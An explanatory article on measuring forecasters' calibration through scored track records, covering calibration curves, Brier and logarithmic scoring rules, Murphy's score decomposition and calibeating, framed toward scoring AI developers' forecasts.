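# Measuring forecasters' calibration with scored track records, and whether AI developers' forecasts can be scored the same way

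## Probability forecasts, track records and calibration

A probability forecast is a stated chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as "a 70% chance of rain in Denver tomorrow." Calibration is how closely the stated chances match how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, about 90% of the things they call 90% likely will happen.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability to each of fifty events over two years, and only thirty-five of them (70%) happen. No single failure shows that she made a mistake, because a 90% forecast allows for one failure in ten. The problem appears only when we consider the fifty forecasts together. She should have expected about five failures but got fifteen, which would very rarely happen by luck unless the events were related, so that one surprise could make many forecasts fail at once.

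*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research up to that year, makes the same point with a more extreme example. A probability of .7 is not invalidated because the statement it was given to turns out false. But if someone gives .7 to each of 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong. The review starts from the view that a probability is a degree of belief, with no "correct" value in the world to compare it with. Each outcome is only a yes or no, so the probabilities have to be checked over many forecasts together.

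A forecasting question is settled once rules written beforehand have decided its outcome. A forecaster's track record is the full set of her dated forecasts with their outcomes, misses included. Calibration is a property of that set. Lichtenstein and colleagues call a judge calibrated if, over the long run and for all statements given the same probability, the proportion that proves true equals that probability. If 70% of the statements to which she gave a probability of 80% come true, she is overconfident, and if 95% do, she is underconfident. In the strict definition the run is infinite, so a record of fifty forecasts gives only an estimate of her calibration.

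### Reading a calibration curve

The usual way to examine calibration is to plot it on a graph. In the method given in the 1976 review, a researcher collects many probabilities for questions whose answers are known or soon will be, and groups similar probabilities together, such as all those from .60 to .69. The researcher then calculates the share that came true in each group and plots it against the group's average stated probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal.

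Suppose the forecaster with the fifty 90% forecasts also made a hundred others, and the whole record looks like this:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 30% | 30 | 11 | 37% |
| 60% | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

Her points fall below the diagonal at the top of the scale and above it at the bottom. Both are signs of overconfidence. When she said 10%, she was in effect 90% sure that the event would *not* happen, but she was right in only about 30 of 40 cases. Overconfidence usually produces a curve that is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it somewhere in the middle.

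If the curve lies entirely below the diagonal, the forecaster consistently overstates the chance of the event, rather than being too certain in both directions. Lichtenstein and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a set of rain forecasts from Salt Lake City. They suspected a natural kind of hedging, since people more readily forgive a forecaster when they carry an umbrella they don't need than when they get soaked.

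A point on a calibration curve can also vary widely by chance when its group contains few forecasts. With three forecasts, the share of events that happened can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one, so an erratic curve may simply be the result of small groups.

### Calibration is not the whole of skill

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid gives the standard example of a forecaster who every day states the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain. Her calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal, but her forecasts tell listeners nothing about tomorrow that they couldn't learn from an almanac.

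If it rains on thirty days out of a hundred, a forecaster who says 30% every day is exactly calibrated. So is a forecaster who says 10% on sixty of the days, when it rains on six, and 60% on the other forty, when it rains on twenty-four. Anyone planning a harvest would want the second forecaster, because her forecasts separate the wetter days from the drier ones. Discrimination, which the statistical literature calls resolution, is how well a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

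A forecaster can also distinguish wet days from dry ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If she says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one, her forecasts are severely underconfident. This fault is easier to work around than the other, because a listener who has seen her record can read "60%" as "yes" and "40%" as "no", whereas a forecast of 30% every day gives the listener no way to tell which days will be wet.

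### Three meanings of "overconfidence"

The word "overconfidence" has been used for longer in psychology than in forecasting, and less precisely. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy reviewed the research and found the word used in three different senses.

One is overrating one's own performance, which they call overestimation, as when a student believes she got five questions out of ten right but got three. About 64% of the empirical studies they found were about it. Another is overplacement, or ranking oneself too high among others, as when a student thinks she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Only about 5% of the studies dealt with that, though many more appear under other names. The remaining 31% or so were about overprecision, which is being too sure that an answer is right. Experimenters typically ask for a quantity, such as the length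 of the Nile, and for a range that the person is 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

These kinds of overconfidence do not necessarily occur together. On hard tests, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tests, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about other people's. Both guesses therefore shift towards what they expected beforehand, and the guess about others shifts further. Whether or not this explanation is right, finding that someone ranks herself too high is not evidence that her 90% ranges are too narrow.

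By their count, about 74% of studies of overestimation ask people for the probability that each of their answers is right, for example on whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. A probability that is too high overrates the person's performance and also overstates her certainty, and the data can't separate the two errors. The same is true of the forecaster with fifty events. Her 90% was too sure about the events, and it also implied forty-five successes where she had thirty-five. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding how far to trust her next "90%", because the correction is the same.

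Her record doesn't show how she ranks among other forecasters, though. Seventy per cent may have been the best that anyone could manage on those questions. Forecasting tournaments are meant to allow that comparison by having many people forecast the same questions under one scoring rule. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), whose project won a large geopolitical forecasting contest sponsored by the US intelligence community, value the format because it makes the track records of people with clashing views comparable.

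### What makes a record usable

Most predictions never enter a record of this kind because they are worded too vaguely to score. Tetlock and colleagues note that "this might happen" can mean a probability as low as .1 or as high as .9, depending on context. "Likely" is not much better. "We cannot rule out" is worse than either, since it is compatible with any outcome. Forecasters who must give a numerical probability can't use vague wording to avoid being scored.

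The forecaster also needs to set a deadline. Tetlock and colleagues describe two defences that experts use when a prediction fails, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A deadline rules out the second defence, but only a settlement rule, written before the event to define what will count as yes, rules out the first.

Such rules matter because measured calibration can depend on how an event is defined. The 1976 review describes a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, 3,174 of them for six-hour periods and 2,936 for twelve-hour periods. Nobody had made clear whether a trace of rain, less than a hundredth of an inch, counted as rain, so the analysts calculated the results both ways. The six-hour forecasts were too high with traces left out, but very well calibrated with traces included. The twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated with traces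 left out, but too low with traces included. The same forecasts could therefore be judged well or badly calibrated depending on a definition chosen afterwards. There was little temptation to misuse that choice in this case, but where a reputation depends on the result, someone who sets the definition afterwards can pick the one that gives the result they want.

The record must also be complete. If the forecaster with thirty-five successes in fifty leaves out ten of her failures, her success rate rises from 70% to 87.5% (thirty-five in forty), and she looks almost perfectly calibrated. This can happen without dishonesty if she remembers her successes better, or publishes a review of her predictions only in good years. A reader who sees only the forty cannot tell that there were fifty unless someone else kept the list from the start.

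The timing of submissions also matters because a forecaster who is ahead partway through a contest may change later forecasts to protect the lead. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes doing this in the first of the York mathematics department's football prediction contests. With a few games to go, he replaced his own probabilities with more cautious ones. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' figures, which the colleague in second place had been submitting throughout. MacKay won, but his last few entries no longer reflected his beliefs. He proposes that everyone submit all their forecasts in advance.

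The choice of questions can also distort a track record. Most people asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia will be wrong and fairly sure of their answer. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that good calibration is impossible on such "deceptive" items, and that an experimenter who uses only a few questions may include too many of them by accident. Their safeguard is to use many questions, but this doesn't help when a forecaster chooses her own questions and picks easy ones.

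### Where the practice comes from

Weather services met these problems first, because they learn the outcomes of their forecasts every day. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of the tornado forecasts in an experimental programme in the United States had been correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats the episode as a landmark in the checking of forecasts. The 95% figure is weak evidence of skill, because tornadoes are so rare that a forecast of "no tornado" every day, everywhere, would also have been right nearly all the time.

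In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that forecasters attach a number to each prediction to show how much weight they gave it. He tried this on 1,951 predictions. Those he marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and those marked "doubtful" 78.7%. His weights separated more reliable predictions from less reliable ones, but his calibration can't be assessed because a label like "doubtful" doesn't specify what share of predictions should come true.

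Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the scoring rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" and "playing the system", so that they studied the scoring system instead of the weather. His rule took the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, on a scale from 0 for perfect to 2 for the worst possible. He wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat it by claiming certainty he did not have would soon learn that he was "fooling nobody but himself". The paper also contains an early calibration table, which sorts 85 rain forecasts into five bands. It rained no more than half the time in any band, even the one for forecasts of 80% and over. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

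The records then grew quickly. According to *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* (1965), the duty forecaster in Philadelphia wrote down probabilities of rain four times a day for two years from February 1963, nearly 3,000 times in all. In 1965 the national weather service began giving the public such probabilities nationwide. Murphy and Winkler's 1984 review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, called the field unique for its very large sets of closely evaluated probability forecasts. Few forecasters in other fields have thousands of outcomes to check their forecasts against, or learn the outcomes by the next morning.

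### What the forecaster cannot see

Dawid proved a theorem that gives reason to doubt that a careful person could notice her own overconfidence by reflection alone, without a scored track record. The theorem applies to an idealised forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability exactly and who learns each result before making the next forecast.

Suppose the forecaster names a temperature each evening that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Over many days, the maximum exceeds her figure 80% of the time. An onlooker would say that she guesses too low. But she believed that each day's maximum had a 50% chance of exceeding her figure, whatever had happened on earlier days, because she already knew those results when she chose it. She must therefore regard the imbalance as an extraordinary coincidence rather than a sign of error. The theorem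 states that, in general, such a forecaster is certain she will be well calibrated in the long run, however strong the evidence against her.

Dawid disliked this conclusion. He thought a forecaster should treat her own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system and change them when they clash with the results, though he admitted that doing so breaks the rules of consistency he had started from. Joseph Kadane, in a published comment, accepted the theorem and was less troubled by it. He pointed out that consistency is a very weak requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is consistent. He also asked what finite run of results should lead a forecaster to conclude that she is miscalibrated, and found Dawid vague on the point.

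Real people are not so rigid, and they do change their minds about themselves. But the forecaster who said "90%" fifty times had reasons that seemed good enough to her each time, and if she reviews them, she will mostly be relying on the same judgement that produced them. The count of thirty-five comes from the outcomes instead. How much can such a count show her, how many forecasts does it take, and can anyone keep one for companies that make predictions about the AI systems they are building?

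## How a proper scoring rule rewards an honest probability

The forecaster whose 90% forecasts came true thirty-five times in fifty can see that 90% was too high. That count is less useful for comparing her with someone whose forecasts covered the whole scale, or for crediting her for telling likely events from unlikely ones. A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known, and the average of those numbers describes the whole record. Because forecasters who know the rule will respond to it, it must give them no reason to report a probability they don't believe.

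### The Brier score

Let p be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score for one yes/no question is (p − x)². A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A record's score is the average across its questions, and lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means the forecaster was certain and wrong every time.

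Of her fifty 90% forecasts, the thirty-five that came true each received a penalty of 0.01 and the fifteen that didn't each received 0.81, for an average of 0.25. Her average would have been the same if she had said 50% every time, because a 50% forecast receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. If she had said 70% every time, her average would have been 0.21.

Published Brier scores use two scales, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2. Brier's original scale runs to 2 because he added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain". The two gaps are equal on a yes/no question, so his scores are exactly double those used here. The ten rain forecasts in his worked example scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the shorter one. The difference is easy to miss, but it matters because a score of 0.20 is only a little better than always saying 50% if the scale ends at 1, and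 far better if it ends at 2. Some statisticians also put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.

### Why the honest report does best

Suppose the forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. By her own lights, there is a chance q that she will pay (1 − p)² and a chance 1 − q that she will pay p². Her expected penalty is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Multiplied out, this is p² − 2pq + q, which can be rewritten as

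(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report doesn't affect the second term. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so she expects the lowest penalty if she reports exactly what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one, as is the case with the Brier score.

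The first term, (p − q)², is the expected penalty for misreporting. It is small for small departures, so someone who believes 70% and says 80% scores 0.01 worse on average. The second term, q(1 − q), is the self-expected score, which she would get on average if her probabilities were right. For a 90% forecast it is 0.09, compared with the 0.25 she actually scored.

The proof holds even if q is not a sensible belief. A proper rule gets the forecaster to state her opinion, and the outcomes show whether that opinion was any good. If q is the true chance instead of her belief, the same algebra shows that the forecast nearer to q has the better expected score.

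### A rule that rewards exaggeration

Squaring the gap can look like an arbitrary complication, since the plain gap between forecast and outcome also measures how far off she was. But consider a forecaster who believes 70% and has to decide what to report:

| Report | Expected penalty, absolute error | Expected penalty, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
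| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises, so her best report is 100%. The same is true for any belief above 50%, and for any belief below 50% her best report is 0%. A record scored this way would fill up with 0s and 100s and would no longer show how likely forecasters thought each event was.

This also happens with real data. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, forecast two days ahead by five runs of a weather model. The spread among the runs understated the uncertainty, as actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as it implied. The researchers multiplied the spread by different factors to find which scored best under each rule. Under four proper rules, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the spread. Under two improper rules, the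 best factors shrank it to a twentieth or a fiftieth of its size, which would present the forecasts as almost exact. One of the improper rules was the linear score, which on a yes/no question equals one minus the absolute error.

Earthquake researchers have ranked competing forecasts with a rule that treats forecasters as gamblers who stake their probabilities against one another. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that this rule is improper in general. They also found that the direction of its bias depends on which other forecasts are being compared.

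Scoring forecasters by how often the outcome they called likelier happened fails in a different way. The rule is proper, because forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. But it is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% expects the same score from reporting 51% or 100%. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a cautious forecaster from a reckless one.

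### The logarithmic score and the failed 99%

The main rival to the Brier score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Her expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope is zero only at p = q, so this rule is strictly proper too. The two rules treat confident failures very differently:

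| Forecast for an event that does not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a failed 99% forecast only a little more than a failed 90% forecast, because the penalty is already near its maximum. The logarithmic score penalizes the failed 99% forecast twice as much, and adds another 2.3 each time the forecaster's stated chance of being wrong shrinks by a further factor of ten.

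The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters mainly for rare events. Both rules give the true probability the best expected score, but they can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is worse. Take an event with a true chance of 0.1%, a figure Serafini and colleagues use because it is close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. Suppose one forecaster says 0.3% and another says 0.01%. The Brier score depends on the absolute distance from the truth, so the second forecaster does better on average. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so the first does better, being three times too high while the second is ten times too low. Even a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than double the true chance under the Brier score, but its expected penalty under the logarithmic score is infinite.

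One way to choose between the Brier and logarithmic scores is to consider who will use the forecasts. People act when a probability passes some threshold, which depends on the burden of acting and the harm it might prevent. A farmer may cover a crop at 40%, and a mayor may evacuate a town at 1%. Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's result that a proper rule for yes/no questions amounts to a weighted average over such thresholds. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. For a grave event, where people would want to act on a small chance, the logarithmic weighting is closer to what they need. Still, *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that forecasts tuned to one scoring rule can serve some users badly.

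Supporters of the logarithmic score make other arguments too. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) judges it better suited to rare events because it is more sensitive to probabilities near zero and one. *The problem with the Brier score* calls for meteorologists to stop using the Brier score because, in simple cases, it gives the better score to the wrong one of two forecasts. The paper acknowledges that "wrong" here means contrary to intuition, so the argument will not persuade anyone whose intuition differs.

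MacKay gives a cleaner example from football, in which Brazil beats Ghana. One player gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning and a draw 45%. Another gave Brazil 50%, a draw 30% and a loss 20%. The second player gets the better Brier score, despite giving less probability to what happened, because he spread the rest more evenly. The logarithmic score puts the first player ahead. This objection to the Brier score doesn't apply to questions with only two possible outcomes.

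The case for the Brier score rests largely on the limit it places on the penalty for any single prediction. In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, Greenberg (2018) was designing an online programme to teach calibration, and did not want one or two terrible predictions to decide how a person compared with others. He notes that where such outliers can occur, it may take many more predictions to judge anyone's skill. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage found that the rule is also distinctive in being symmetric. A forecaster who believes 10% and says 20% loses as much, on average, as one who believes 20% and says 10%. Whether this symmetry is an advantage depends on the events being forecast. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) describes it as an inability to distinguish overestimates from underestimates of equal size, a distinction most people would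 want to make for a dangerous event.

Infinite penalties also cause practical trouble. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used the Brier score and noted that the logarithmic score would have required adjusting forecasts of exactly 0 and 100%, which were "not uncommon" in its data. An organiser can forbid forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9%. This caps a single penalty at 6.9, but nobody can then get credit for correctly saying one in a million. MacKay's department switched its football contest to the logarithmic score after 2014 and left the penalty uncapped. Towards the end, some players gave 100% to outcomes that didn't happen and finished with a score of minus infinity.

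He also describes a proper rule made for the earthquake case. The forecaster receives a payment reduced in proportion to the stated chance of an earthquake, and if one strikes, she also loses the size of the natural logarithm of that chance. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten costs her about a tenth of her normal payment, but it cuts the extra loss if an earthquake strikes from 13.8 times that payment to 2.3 times. Unlike the Brier and logarithmic scores, this rule treats "yes" and "no" differently.

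None of these rules can make up for events that haven't happened. If a hundred independent questions each have a true chance of 0.1%, there is about a 90% chance that all of them will settle as "no". If they do, a forecaster who said zero throughout will come first under either score. The infinite penalty applies only if one of the events happens.

### Scoring dates and quantities

Many forecasts concern when something will happen or how large a figure will be. A forecaster might say that she is 80% sure a bridge will open between 6 and 16 months from now, with a 10% chance that it opens earlier and a 10% chance that it opens later. Her interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is 2/α times the distance by which the range missed, where 1 − α is the probability she gave the range. For an 80% range, α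 is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10.

If the bridge opens in month 12, she scores 10, the width of her range. If it opens in month 19, she scores 10 + 10 × 3 = 40. A bolder colleague who said 10 to 12 months would score 2 in the first case and 2 + 10 × 7 = 72 in the second.

The multiplier makes the rule proper. Moving the upper end of the range out by a month loses her one point for certain and saves her ten if the bridge opens later still. The move is worth making only while she thinks the chance of such a late opening is above 10%, and an honest 80% range ends where that chance reaches 10%. The lower end works the same way.

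Checking only how often the ranges contain the truth would not be enough. In a simulation of 100,000 forecasts, Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of producing 95% ranges, all of which held the true value almost exactly 95% of the time. Comparing the ranges' average width would have been misleading too, because the method with the narrowest ranges on average shrank its range to a single point just when uncertainty was greatest. Its average interval score was 10.64, worse than the 9.55 for ranges based on the true odds at each step.

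A forecaster may instead give a full set of probabilities over possible dates. The logarithmic score can handle these, but it gives no credit for probability placed near the correct date. If the bridge opens in month 12, a forecaster who put most of her probability on month 11 gets the same score as one who put most of it on month 30, if both gave month 12 the same probability. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that this is right because only the probability given to the true outcome should count. Gneiting and Raftery thought that debatable, and noted that atmospheric scientists had argued the opposite and designed rules sensitive to distance.

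The continuous ranked probability score is one of these. Matheson and Winkler introduced it in 1976, in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. A set of probabilities over dates implies, for every moment, a probability that the event has happened by then. The rule calculates the Brier score for that probability at each moment and adds up the scores over time. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the bridge opens at month 10, 50% at month 11 and 30% at month 12, and it opens at month 12. Her forecast implied a 20% chance that the bridge was already open between months 10 and 11, and a 70% chance between months 11 and 12, but it was closed throughout. Her score is 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.53, measured in months. A colleague who gave 100% to month 11 would score 1, because he was off by one month. If the bridge had opened at month 11, he would have scored 0 and she would have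 scored 0.13.

Neither score can be fully calculated until the bridge opens, which is a practical reason to ask a yes/no question with a deadline instead, such as whether the bridge will open by the end of next year.

### Judging a score against a baseline

Raw Brier scores depend on both the forecaster's ability and the difficulty of the questions, so the same score can be impressive on one set of questions and poor on another. Where it rains on one day in ten, a person who says 10% every day will score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which beats a score of 0.10. Where it rains on half of all days, forecasting 50% every day scores 0.25, and a score of 0.10 would be impressive.

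Meteorologists try to correct for this with a skill score, which is the share of the baseline's penalty that the forecaster removed. It equals 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's. Perfect forecasts get 1, forecasts no better than the baseline get 0, and worse ones get negative scores. In the dry place, a Brier score of 0.10 gives a skill score of about −0.11.

The forecaster's full record of 150 forecasts, across all four of her probability levels, has a Brier score of 0.237. Of the 150 events, 72 happened, so someone who said 48% every time would have scored 0.250. Her skill is about 0.05. She knew something about which events were more likely, but her overconfidence cancelled most of the benefit. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because nobody could have known the 48% beforehand. Brier allowed for this in his ten-day example, where it rained on three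 days. On his doubled scale, a forecaster who said 30% every day would have scored 0.42, and one who relied on a past average of 20% would have scored 0.44.

Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the outcomes also help set the baseline. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the gain from exploiting this shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. Skill scores also give the same error different weight in different climates. An error of ten percentage points worsens the Brier score by 0.01 on average in either climate, but dividing by the baseline turns that into 0.04 in the wet place and 0.11 in the dry one. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from contests about different events.

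Comparing forecasters is safer when they answered the same questions. If they chose their own, as they did in the data for *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, an analyst can still compare them one question at a time. That study took each person's Brier score on a question, subtracted the average score of everyone who answered it, and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores varied. Someone who scores 0.20 on a question where the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10 gets −1. This keeps forecasters from looking better just because they picked easy questions. The method works only if other people forecast the same event, and it measures a forecaster only against them, so she can get a good result on a question that everybody, including her, got badly wrong.

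## Finding miscalibration in a score, and how many forecasts it takes

A forecaster can't tell from a Brier score of 0.23 alone whether she was too sure of herself, was bad at telling likely events from unlikely ones, or faced hard questions. In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the score into parts that correspond to these possibilities.

### Murphy's split

To make the split, put all forecasts of the same probability into one group. Call the stated probability p, the share of the group's events that happened g, and the share of all events in the record that happened f. Then

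Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average of (p − g)², discrimination is the average of (g − f)², and uncertainty is f(1 − f). The averages run over all the forecasts, so a large group counts for more than a small one.

Suppose the forecaster had made only two kinds of forecast. She said 90% fifty times, and 35 of those events happened, as before. She also said 30% fifty times, and 15 of those events happened. Half of all the events happened, so f is 0.5.

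| Stated probability (p) | Forecasts | Share that happened (g) | (p − g)² | (g − f)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 50 | 30% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so her score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.23. Scoring the hundred forecasts one by one gives the same figure. All of the calibration error comes from the 90% group. (Meteorologists call this part "reliability", so in their papers a low reliability is good.)

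Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation that makes the parts easier to interpret by comparing three sets of forecasts for the same events. Her own forecasts score 0.23. If someone corrected them in hindsight, changing every 90% to 70%, they would score 0.21. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. The calibration error is how much the correction lowers her score (0.23 − 0.21), and the discrimination is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than the constant 50% (0.25 − 0.21). In her earlier record of 150 forecasts at four levels, the calibration error was 0.021 and the discrimination 0.033, so miscalibration cancelled nearly two-thirds of what she had gained by sorting the events.

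Discrimination is harder to interpret when the questions are about different things, because it depends on how each question is worded. "Yes" always means the same thing in a set of rain forecasts, but an organiser can ask whether a ceasefire will hold or whether it will collapse. Suppose the organiser had worded the fifty 30% questions the other way round. The forecaster would have said 70%, and 35 of the fifty answers would have been "yes". Both groups would then have 70% "yes" answers, so her discrimination would be zero, even though she knew just as much. Uncertainty would fall to 0.21, the calibration error would stay at 0.02, and the score would still be 0.23.

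Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, faced this problem with data from the US intelligence community's geopolitical contest, whose hundreds of questions ranged from elections to the spread of disease. They propose regrouping the answers in many ways and averaging the results. In the example, the score after correction is 0.21 under either wording, so it is safer to quote than discrimination.

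### The score she expected

The forecaster could have calculated her self-expected score, the average of p(1 − p), on the day she made her forecasts. That score is 0.09 for the 90% forecasts and 0.21 for the 30% forecasts, or 0.15 overall. Her actual score was 0.23. She needed the outcomes to find the gap of 0.08, because her beliefs alone could only give her the 0.15.

The gap is four times the calibration error. Changing her 90% forecasts to 70% would remove only 0.02 of it. The other 0.06 comes from uncertainty she didn't know about. She thought the fifty events were nearly certain, in which case her forecasts would have scored 0.09 each on average, but even correct 70% forecasts average 0.21 each.

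Bad luck is a poor explanation for the gap of 0.08. MacKay gives a formula for the part of a Brier score that depends on luck. For one forecast, the variance of that part is (2p − 1)²p(1 − p) if the stated probability p is right. For the average of her hundred forecasts, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.021, provided the events are independent. The gap is nearly four times that.

An actual score worse than the self-expected one usually points to overconfidence, and a better one to underconfidence. But each group contributes (g − p)(1 − 2p) to the gap between the two scores. This term can be positive or negative, so overconfidence in one part of the scale can cancel out underconfidence in another and leave no gap. Errors can't cancel out in the calibration error because it squares each group's error.

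*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2023), by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus who writes as nikos, compared self-expected scores with actual scores for simulated forecasters. Each of 1,000 runs had 1,000 questions, with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 100%. When nikos made the forecasts systematically too extreme or too timid, the self-expected score changed much more than the actual score. Random noise mostly worsened the actual score. A low self-expected score with a high actual score was therefore a fairly clear sign of overconfidence. When both were high, the comparison couldn't distinguish an excellent forecaster with hard questions from a poor one who wasn't overconfident.

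The gap can't replace the score, because it is easy to game. If a forecaster says 50% every time, their actual and self-expected scores are both 0.25, so they get a perfect gap of zero. nikos called the method exploratory and did not try it on real people.

Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus made a similar comparison with real forecasts. On 64 settled yes/no questions about AI, the platform's pooled forecast, a median of its users' probabilities, had a Brier score of 0.207. They simulated the outcomes many times, assuming the pool's average probability for each question was exactly right, and nearly a quarter of the simulated records scored worse than 0.207. The real score was somewhat worse than a calibrated pool would typically get, but chance could easily explain the difference. They concluded that they could neither claim perfect calibration nor rule it out.

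The 64 questions could not support a stronger conclusion, and the result applies only to the pooled forecast. A pooled forecast can be well calibrated even when many of its forecasters are not, because their errors may cancel. The simulation also treated the questions as independent, although many AI developments depend on the same things, such as access to hardware. Finally, the staff were assessing their own platform, and one reader gave this as a reason for others to repeat the analysis.

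### Calibration without knowledge

Someone who always forecasts the base rate is calibrated, but their forecasts are useless. Good calibration doesn't even require knowing the base rate. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) cites a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee a calibration error close to zero in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be.

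The method uses only the forecaster's own record. Roughly, she looks for a probability that has matched its results so far, such as 40% if it rained on 40% of the days when she said 40%. If there isn't one, she finds two neighbouring probabilities, one too low and one too high, and chooses between them at random so that the errors tend to cancel. The choice has to be random because an opponent who controlled the weather could otherwise work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time.

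Few people would run such a procedure on purpose, but because it exists, a low calibration error does not prove expertise. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score, not by calibration alone.

A forecaster can also mislead listeners and still look calibrated, as a commenter on *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* pointed out. Suppose she correctly believes that half her events have a 50% chance and the other half a 70% chance. If she says 60% for all of them, 60% will happen and she will look calibrated, although she overstated some chances and understated others. A listener who checks only calibration will miss this, but her Brier score would be worse by 0.01 on average than if she had reported her beliefs, so comparing scores might reveal it.

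Calibration still matters to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that calibration is equivalent to leaving those people with no regrets of a particular kind. If a farmer takes calibrated forecasts at face value and picks the best action each time, he could not have done better by always treating "40%" as some other number. This holds for any bounded costs and benefits. He might still have done much better with a forecaster who knew more.

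### Correcting someone else's forecasts

An outsider who has the forecaster's record can correct her calibration while keeping her discrimination. He says 70% when she says 90%, because 70% of her 90% forecasts have come true, and he repeats her forecast when she says 30%. His score over the hundred forecasts is 0.21, which is better than hers by exactly her calibration error. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating".

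He needs to know only her past results, not anything about the events. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can fix poor calibration but can't improve discrimination.

He got the 0.21 in hindsight, though, using all hundred outcomes to choose the 70%. Foster and Hart's main result is that he can get the same improvement in the long run by correcting each forecast as she makes it. Each time she states a probability, he answers with the share of her earlier forecasts at that probability that came true. This works for any events and any forecasts, even if she is trying to make him fail, provided she uses a limited number of different probabilities.

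The long run can take hundreds of forecasts. After t forecasts that use K different probabilities, the theorem limits his shortfall from the hindsight score to K(ln t + 1)/t. With two probabilities and a hundred forecasts, that limit is 0.11, far more than the 0.02 he hopes to gain. The limit falls below 0.02 only after more than 700 forecasts.

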